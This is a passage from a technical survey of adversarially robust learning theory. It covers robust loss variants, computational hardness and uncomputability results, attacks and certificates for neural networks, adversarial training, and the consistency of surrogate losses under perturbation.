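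This is the earlier split into ordinary and boundary error, with a weaker condition in the second term. If x belongs to U(x), the corrected risk is at least the ordinary risk and at most the robust risk. The classifier with the two patches has a corrected risk of 1, as it should.

The correction does not restore proper learning. In the construction with shared and private patches, every classifier correctly labels the inputs in its own block, so the original and corrected losses are equal there and a proper learner still has to guess.

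The jump at ρ also makes it harder to show that a best classifier exists. Bungert and colleagues could not prove this for either version of the loss when the learner may choose among essentially all classifiers. They prove it when min(q/ρ, 1) replaces the jump. Under fairly general assumptions, the lowest risk then approaches the lowest robust risk as ρ shrinks to 0. With this replacement, the corrected loss is the larger of the ordinary 0/1 loss and min(q/ρ, 1). Its Rademacher complexity is at most the sum of the complexities of those two losses, so ERM still properly learns every class of finite VC dimension.

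## Computing the robust loss and replacing it in training

The guarantees for RERM and for votes are stated in terms of the number of training examples, with each run of RERM treated as a single step, however long it takes. But checking even one classifier on one example may require searching infinitely many points. Fast methods exist for linear classifiers when some half-space makes no robust mistakes. For neural networks, people approximate the search and replace the 0/1 loss with a smoother function.

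### Half-spaces without robust mistakes

By the margin formula, a half-space has no robust loss on the training sample exactly when y_i(w·x_i + b) > r‖w‖\* for every example. With ℓ∞ balls, ‖w‖\* is |w_1| + … + |w_p|. We can add a variable u_j for each weight, require u_j ≥ w_j and u_j ≥ −w_j, and ask for

y_i(w·x_i + b) ≥ r(u_1 + … + u_p) + 1

for every i. The 1 replaces the strict inequality at no cost, because multiplying w, b and the u_j by a large enough number turns any positive gap into a gap of at least 1. All the conditions are now linear, so linear programming finds a solution in polynomial time if there is one. For 60,000 pictures of 784 pixels, the program has 1,569 variables and 61,568 constraints.

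*On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan, 2019) proves that linear classifiers are learnable in polynomial time in this realizable case, at the full radius r. In 2020, Montasser and colleagues extended the result to other regions. They first note that a half-space is right on all of U(x) exactly when it is right on the convex hull of U(x), so the learner can treat every region as convex.

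Their method needs a routine that takes a half-space and an example and either confirms that the robust loss is zero or returns a point z in the perturbation region that the half-space misclassifies. If we set b = 0 for simplicity, each such z gives a linear condition, y(w·z) > 0, which the current w violates and every solution satisfies. The ellipsoid method uses these violated conditions to shrink the set of possible weights and finds a solution within on the order of p²B rounds, where B is the number of bits needed to write the numbers down.

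The routine is fast if there is a fast separation oracle, a procedure that takes any point and either confirms that it lies in U(x) or returns a hyperplane with the point on one side and the region on the other. Conversely, anyone who can quickly compute the robust loss of every half-space can build an approximate separation oracle by searching for a half-space that labels all of U(x) +1 and the given point −1.

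### Half-spaces with noisy labels

In the agnostic setting, finding a good half-space is intractable even for the ordinary loss, under standard complexity assumptions. For Euclidean balls and inputs scaled to norm at most 1, Montasser and colleagues report that proper agnostic learning takes time exponential in 1/r. Their own result assumes a milder kind of noise, where some half-space is robust at radius r on the correct labels and each label then flips independently with probability η < 1/2. **For any ℓp ball and any fixed c > 0, their algorithm finds a half-space whose robust risk at radius (1−c)r is at most η + ε, in time polynomial in p, 1/ε, 1/r and 1/(1−2η).** Their summary omits the smaller radius, which appears in the detailed theorem (stated for r/2) and in a remark after it.

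The algorithm minimises a convex loss with two slopes. For a score s = y(w·x), with ‖w‖\* at most 1, the loss is (1−λ)(1 − s/r) when s ≤ r and λ(1 − s/r) when s > r, where λ is just above η. The second slope matters because a confident, correct prediction incurs a large loss when the label has been flipped.

Suppose η = 0.1 and λ = 0, which gives the ordinary hinge loss, scaled to the radius. If the score with the correct label is 10r, the expected loss over the label flip is 0.1 × 11 = 1.1. At a score of 0 it is 1, so a half-space whose boundary runs through the input has a lower expected loss than one that gives the correct label a score of 10r. With λ = 0.1, the expected loss is 0.18 at every score from r upwards, so large scores are no longer penalized, and it rises steadily to 0.9 as the score falls from r to 0.

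### Quadratic boundaries

Suppose each classifier in H outputs the sign of a quadratic polynomial in the p coordinates. If some member of H has zero ordinary empirical risk, a linear program can again find one, because a polynomial's value at a given input is linear in its coefficients. For the robust loss, even checking whether a given classifier misclassifies any point in a single perturbation region is hard.

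To see this, take a graph with p vertices and give each vertex a coordinate. A point whose coordinates are all 1 or −1 splits the vertices into two groups. The polynomial

c(z) = the sum of (1 − z_i z_j)/2 over all edges between vertices i and j

then counts the edges that run between the groups. Let h output +1 where c(z) < k and −1 elsewhere, and let U(0) be the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1 around 0. Since c is linear in each coordinate separately, it reaches its maximum over this ball at a corner. The robust loss of h on (0, +1) is therefore 1 exactly when some split of the vertices cuts at least k edges. For a triangle, the best split cuts two of the three edges, so the loss is 1 for k = 2 and 0 for k = 3. For large graphs this is the max-cut problem, which is NP-hard.

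This alone does not make learning hard, because a constant classifier is robust at any single example. Awasthi and colleagues therefore choose on the order of p² labelled points so that any quadratic classifier that is right on all of them must be close to one particular hard polynomial. They prove that, unless NP = RP (that is, unless fast randomised algorithms exist for every problem in NP), no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish between two cases:

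- some quadratic classifier has no robust loss on any of the points at radius r;
- no quadratic classifier achieves this even at a smaller radius, of order r/√a.

Maximising such polynomials over the corners of a cube is hard to approximate even within a factor of a. Under a slightly stronger assumption, known results allow a to grow like a small power of log p. But the same paper gives a polynomial-time learner that loses only a factor of order √log p in the radius. Learning in polynomial time may therefore require a smaller radius, but the necessary reduction grows very slowly with p. Without any reduction, even finding a quadratic classifier with a robust risk below 1/4 is hard.

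These results also limit the voting methods, since every voter comes from a run of RERM. They do not by themselves rule out a fast improper learner that avoids RERM. However, Bubeck and colleagues found a task that a fast algorithm can learn for the ordinary loss. Under cryptographic assumptions, no fast algorithm can learn it robustly, even though a moderate number of examples contains enough information to do so.

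### A class that no program can learn robustly

Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner (2024), in *On the Computability of Robust PAC Learning*, ignore running time and require only that the learner be a program that eventually stops. They construct a class that a program can learn for the ordinary loss but that no program can learn for the robust loss, even though a robust learner exists as a mathematical function.

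The construction uses a numbered list of logical statements and a numbered list of possible proofs. Statement i has three inputs, a_i, b_i and c_i, and proof j has one point, q_j. The classifiers are thresholds on the sequence a_0, b_0, c_0, a_1, …, with +1 before the threshold and −1 after it, and they all label every q_j with +1. The relevant regions are:

- U(a_i) contains a_i and every q_j;
- U(b_i) contains only b_i;
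- U(c_i) contains b_i, c_i and each q_j for which proof j proves statement i.

A program can check whether a given proof proves a given statement, so it can decide whether a given point lies in a given region. But Alonzo Church showed that no program can decide for every statement whether a proof exists.

Now let the example be (a_i, +1) with probability 1/2, (b_i, +1) with probability 1/6 and (c_i, −1) with probability 1/3. The label that a classifier gives to b_i limits how low its robust risk can be:

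| | b_i labelled −1 | b_i labelled +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Statement i has no proof | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Statement i has a proof | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Labelling b_i with +1 causes a robust loss on c_i, whose region contains b_i. Labelling it −1 causes a loss on b_i. If a proof exists, the regions of a_i and c_i also overlap, so the classifier must make a robust mistake on one of them as well. The wrong label for b_i therefore gives a robust loss at least 1/6 higher than the right one, whether or not the classifier belongs to H.

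If a program could learn this class to within ε = 0.1 with probability at least 2/3, we could run it on every possible sample of the required size and compute which label b_i is most likely to get. That would let us decide whether any given statement i has a proof, which no program can do.

This result covers improper learners in the agnostic setting. In the realizable setting, Gourdeau and colleagues prove a weaker result, for proper learners only. In their proof, a learner has to choose one label for all the odd numbers, and the right choice depends on which of two programs ever stops.

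Being able to compute the robust loss is neither necessary nor sufficient for running RERM. Gourdeau and colleagues give one class where a program can run RERM but cannot compute the loss of every classifier, because RERM only needs to consider some well-behaved members of the class. In another, a program can compute every loss but cannot run RERM on every sample. If some classifier is known to have zero robust loss on the sample, the program can search H until it finds one. Otherwise, the search may never end, since a better classifier could always come later in the list. The 2019 reduction from agnostic to realizable learning calls RERM on samples where it isn't known whether any classifier has zero robust loss, so it can't be used for such a class.

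All of these constructions need infinitely many inputs. For images of a fixed size with a fixed number of brightness levels, a program could in principle try every point and every classifier, so the only obstacle is computing time.

### Attacks and certificates

For a neural network, nobody can afford to check every point of a region, but it is often possible to settle the loss without doing so. An attack searches U(x) for a mislabelled point. If it finds one, the robust loss is 1. A certificate is a proof that the network gives every point of U(x) the label y, so the robust loss is 0. If neither succeeds, the loss remains unknown. On any set of test examples, therefore,

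**fraction successfully attacked ≤ empirical robust risk ≤ 1 − fraction certified.**

For example, Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained network correctly classified 43.5 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test pictures under attack at radius 0.031, so its empirical robust risk is at least 56.5 per cent. The attack gives no upper bound, because a stronger attack might also succeed on the remaining pictures. The sampling error is small by comparison. By Hoeffding's inequality, the empirical robust risk on 10,000 test pictures is within 1.4 percentage points of the robust risk with probability at least 95 per cent.

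The gap between what an attack finds and the true risk can be large. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* notes that many defences without proofs later failed against stronger attacks or attacks adapted to them. Researchers therefore combine several attacks and count an image as misclassified if any of them succeeds. AutoAttack, which Robey uses on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255 (about 0.031), combines four attacks, with up to 100 iterations and five restarts.

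Certificates err in the other direction. A common type works through the network layer by layer and computes an interval that must contain each neuron's output. Suppose the score of a small network is

f(z) = 1.5 − max(z, 0) − max(−z, 0),

and U(0) is the interval from −r to r. The two neurons are never positive together, so the lowest score in the region is 1.5 − r. The interval method doesn't take this into account. It allows both neurons to reach r at once, and gives a lower bound of only 1.5 − 2r. For an example labelled +1, the outcome depends on the radius:

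| Radius | True robust loss | Attack | Interval certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.75 | 0 | fails | succeeds |
| from 0.75 to just below 1.5 | 0 | fails | fails |
| 1.5 or more | 1 | succeeds if it tries an endpoint | fails |

Splitting the region at 0 closes the gap. Only one neuron can be positive on each half, so the intervals then give the exact minimum. In a larger network, each neuron that can be either on or off within the region may require another split, and twenty such neurons can produce about a million pieces. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* reports that certified defences have had trouble scaling to highly expressive networks and to datasets the size of ImageNet, and this growth in the number of pieces helps explain why.

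For quadratic classifiers with ℓ∞ balls, Awasthi and colleagues get an attack and a certificate from the same computation. They replace each coordinate of the perturbation with a vector of length at most r, and each product of two coordinates with an inner product. This gives a semidefinite program, which computers can solve in polynomial time to any desired accuracy. Ordinary perturbations are the special case in which all the vectors lie on one line, so the program's maximum is at least as bad for the classifier as the worst real perturbation. If this maximum does not change the label, the classifier is robust at x. Otherwise, a randomised rounding step turns the vectors back into numbers and produces a real perturbation that changes the label, although its size may exceed r by a factor of order √log p, where p is the number of coordinates. For 784 pixels, √(ln p) is about 2.6, ignoring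 constant factors.

They also use semidefinite programming to attack networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, and they test the attack on MNIST.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training puts an attack inside the training loop. It repeats two steps on small batches of examples:

1. For each example (x, y), start at a point of U(x) and take several small steps in the direction that most increases a smooth loss, moving back into U(x) whenever a step leaves it.
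2. Adjust the network's weights to lower the loss at the points found in step 1.

With ten attack steps, one update of the weights costs roughly eleven times as much as in ordinary training.

This procedure would be RERM if step 1 always found the worst point and step 2 always found the best weights for the 0/1 loss. For a linear classifier and an ℓ∞ ball, step 1 can be exact, because the worst direction is the same everywhere in the region. A network's score is nonlinear, so the attack may stop at a point that is not the worst. The training loss is then too low, and lowering it further may produce a network that withstands this attack without being robust. Step 2 is also only a local search and may not find the best weights.

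In the realizable setting, the theory of votes requires each minimiser to classify every point in the perturbation regions of its training examples correctly. Yang and colleagues' network classified 93.5 per cent of its training images correctly under attack, so it does not meet this condition even for the attack they used. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* suggests turning its voting method into variants of adversarial training that generalise better, but does not test any.

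*Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* recounts that Rice and colleagues described robust overfitting in 2020. Continued adversarial training can keep lowering the robust loss on the training data while the network performs worse under attack on new data. Uniform convergence would limit the gap between the robust loss on the training data and the robust loss on new data. When that gap widens in this way, lowering the training loss further, as RERM aims to do, no longer makes the network more robust.

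One remedy is to save the network at regular intervals, attack each saved version on examples kept out of training, and return the version with the lowest error. With 200 saved versions and 5,000 held-out examples, Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound guarantee, with probability at least 95 per cent, that every measured error rate is within 3 percentage points of its true value. The chosen version's true error under this attack is then at most 6 points above the lowest among the 200. The guarantee does not cover stronger attacks, and the method cannot help if none of the saved versions is robust.

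The choice of smooth loss creates another difficulty when there are more than two labels. The usual choice is the cross-entropy, −ln q, where q is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Suppose there are three labels and the region contains two points:

| Point | Correct label | Second label | Third label | Cross-entropy | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z_1 | 0.35 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 1.05 | right |
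| z_2 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.80 | wrong |

An attack that maximises the cross-entropy picks z_1 and misses the mistake at z_2. An attack that maximises the lead of a wrong label over the correct one would find it. With two labels and one score, maximising the cross-entropy doesn't have this problem, because the point with the lowest score for the correct label also has the highest loss. In a chapter of his thesis, Robey casts adversarial training as a non-zero-sum game, so that the attacker's gain need not equal the learner's loss.

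### Why convex surrogates can fail

Minimizing a surrogate loss can fail to minimize the robust 0/1 loss, even with two labels, a perfect attack and unlimited data. Suppose the classifier computes a score f(z) and outputs +1 if the score is positive and −1 otherwise. The ordinary surrogate loss on (x, y) is φ(yf(x)), where φ is a continuous, non-negative, non-increasing function that tends to 0 as its argument grows. The robust version is the largest value of φ(yf(z)) over z in U(x).

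A surrogate is consistent if, for every distribution, any sequence of score functions whose surrogate risk approaches its minimum also has 0/1 risk approaching its minimum. The score functions may be any measurable functions, not just those in some class. Every convex φ with a negative slope at 0, including the hinge and logistic losses, is consistent for the ordinary loss, but Meunier and colleagues showed in 2022 that no convex φ is consistent for the robust loss.

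A single input is enough to prove this. Let x always be 0, let the labels +1 and −1 be equally likely, and let U(0) be the interval from −r to r for some r > 0. A constant classifier has a robust risk of 1/2, and no classifier can do better.

For any score function f, the largest loss in the region is at least the loss at 0. The robust surrogate risk is therefore at least

½φ(f(0)) + ½φ(−f(0)) ≥ φ(0),

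where the inequality is the definition of convexity at the midpoint. The score function that is 0 everywhere achieves φ(0), so this is the minimum.

Now let f_n be 1/n at the point 0 and −1/n everywhere else. The region contains both scores. If the label is +1, the worst point has score −1/n, and if the label is −1, the worst point has score 1/n. The loss is φ(−1/n) in both cases, which tends to φ(0) as n grows. But f_n labels some point of the region +1 and some point −1, so it makes a robust mistake whatever the label is. **The surrogate risk of f_n approaches its minimum while its robust risk stays at 1, twice the optimum.**

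With the hinge loss, max(0, 1−s), f_100 has a surrogate risk of 1.01, and the minimum is 1. Constant scores between −1 and 1 attain this minimum and have a robust risk of 1/2. The surrogate risk of f_100 is 0.01 higher than theirs, but its robust risk is 1/2 higher. No such difference arises with the ordinary loss, because every classifier has an ordinary risk of 1/2 on this distribution.

### Surrogates that avoid the problem

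The counterexample works because scores close to 0 are optimal for the surrogate. Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, prove that nothing else can go wrong. For balls of a fixed radius, a surrogate is consistent for the robust loss exactly when

**the infimum over s of ½φ(s) + ½φ(−s) is less than φ(0).**

Under this condition, when the two labels are equally likely, a score of 0 is strictly worse than some other score, so a near-optimal score function cannot hover around 0. A convex φ never satisfies it, since the average is always at least φ(0). Some losses that are not convex fail as well:

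| Surrogate φ(s) | φ(0) | Infimum of the average | Consistent for the robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge: max(0, 1−s) | 1 | 1 | no |
| Logistic: ln(1 + e^(−s)) | 0.693 | 0.693 | no |
| Sigmoid: 1/(1 + e^s) | 0.5 | 0.5 | no |
| Shifted sigmoid: 1/(1 + e^(s−1)) | 0.731 | 0.5 | yes |
| ρ-margin: min(1, max(0, 1−s/ρ)) | 1 | 0.5 | yes |

The ρ-margin loss is 1 for scores up to 0, falls linearly to 0 at s = ρ, and stays at 0 for higher scores. Here ρ > 0 is a margin, no longer a fraction of the region. At s = ρ the average is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 1/2, which is less than φ(0) = 1. On the single input above, the ρ-margin surrogate gives f_n a risk of 1 and the constant score ρ a risk of 1/2, so it ranks them correctly.

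For this loss, a direct argument proves consistency for any regions. The ρ-margin loss is 1 wherever the classifier is wrong, so the surrogate risk of f is at least its robust risk. Conversely, give any classifier h the scores ρ and −ρ in place of its labels. The largest ρ-margin loss in a region is then exactly the robust 0/1 loss of h, so the two risks have the same infimum. Hence

robust risk of f − lowest robust risk ≤ surrogate risk of f − lowest surrogate risk.

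A score function within 0.01 of the best surrogate risk is therefore within 0.01 of the best robust risk. Frank and Niles-Weed prove a linear bound of this kind and leave open whether similar bounds hold for other losses. They also mention concurrent work showing that the ρ-margin loss remains consistent when the learner must choose from a typical function class.

However, the ρ-margin loss is hard to minimise. It is flat below 0, so examples with clearly wrong scores contribute nothing to the gradient. A better optimisation method cannot always avoid the difficulty. For half-spaces with weights of any size, multiplying w and b by a large number makes the ρ-margin risk approach the robust 0/1 risk, so an algorithm that always minimised the ρ-margin risk would come close to minimising the robust 0/1 risk. In the agnostic setting, that is intractable even when U(x) = {x}.

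### When convex losses still work

Convex losses are safe when the classes are far enough apart. Every robust mistake has a surrogate loss of at least φ(0), so for any non-increasing surrogate with φ(0) > 0,

robust risk ≤ surrogate risk / φ(0).

With the logistic loss, a robust surrogate risk of 0.05 therefore guarantees a robust risk of at most 0.05/0.693, or about 7 per cent. If the classes are more than 2r apart, the classifier that assigns each point to the nearest class makes no robust mistakes, and scaling up its scores drives the surrogate risk to 0. Any sequence of classifiers whose surrogate risk tends to 0 then has a robust risk that tends to 0 too. Yang and colleagues found that the image classes they measured were this far apart at the usual radii, with a few exceptions. If the underlying distributions are also this far apart, the surrogate's inconsistency does not explain the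 poor results of adversarial training on those benchmarks.

When the lowest robust risk is above 0, the answer depends on whether there is essentially one best classifier. Frank (2024), in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, treats two adversarial Bayes classifiers as equivalent if every classifier that agrees with both of them wherever they agree is also optimal. For inputs with a probability density and balls of a fixed radius, she proves that **a convex surrogate is consistent for a given distribution exactly when all its adversarial Bayes classifiers are equivalent in this sense.**

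In one of Frank's examples, the inputs in two classes are normally distributed with the same variance and different means. The best classifier is unique exactly when r is less than half the distance between the means. Suppose the classes are equally likely, with means 1 and −1 for the labels +1 and −1, and standard deviation 1. At r = 0.5, the threshold 0 is optimal, with a robust risk of about 0.31, and convex losses work.

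They fail at r = 1.5 because the adversary can subtract 1 from every positive input and add 1 to every negative one, which gives both classes the same distribution. No classifier can then have a robust risk below 1/2, and both constant classifiers achieve 1/2. These two classifiers disagree everywhere, so they could be equivalent only if every classifier were optimal. But a classifier that alternates between +1 and −1 on stripes of width 1 has a robust risk of 1, because every perturbation region is 3 wide and contains both labels, so the two are not equivalent. If the stripes have scores 1/n and −1/n, the surrogate risk is φ(−1/n), which again tends to the minimum φ(0) as n grows. The failure on a single input therefore also occurs for smooth, familiar distributions when the radius is large enough.

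In Frank's other example, the distributions are normal with the same mean and different variances, and the best classifier is unique at every radius. A small radius does not guarantee uniqueness in general. Frank cites a one-dimensional distribution whose adversarial Bayes classifier is not unique for any r > 0, even though its ordinary Bayes classifier is. She leaves open which well-behaved distributions have a unique adversarial Bayes classifier at small radii, and there is still no general method for checking uniqueness in more than one dimension.
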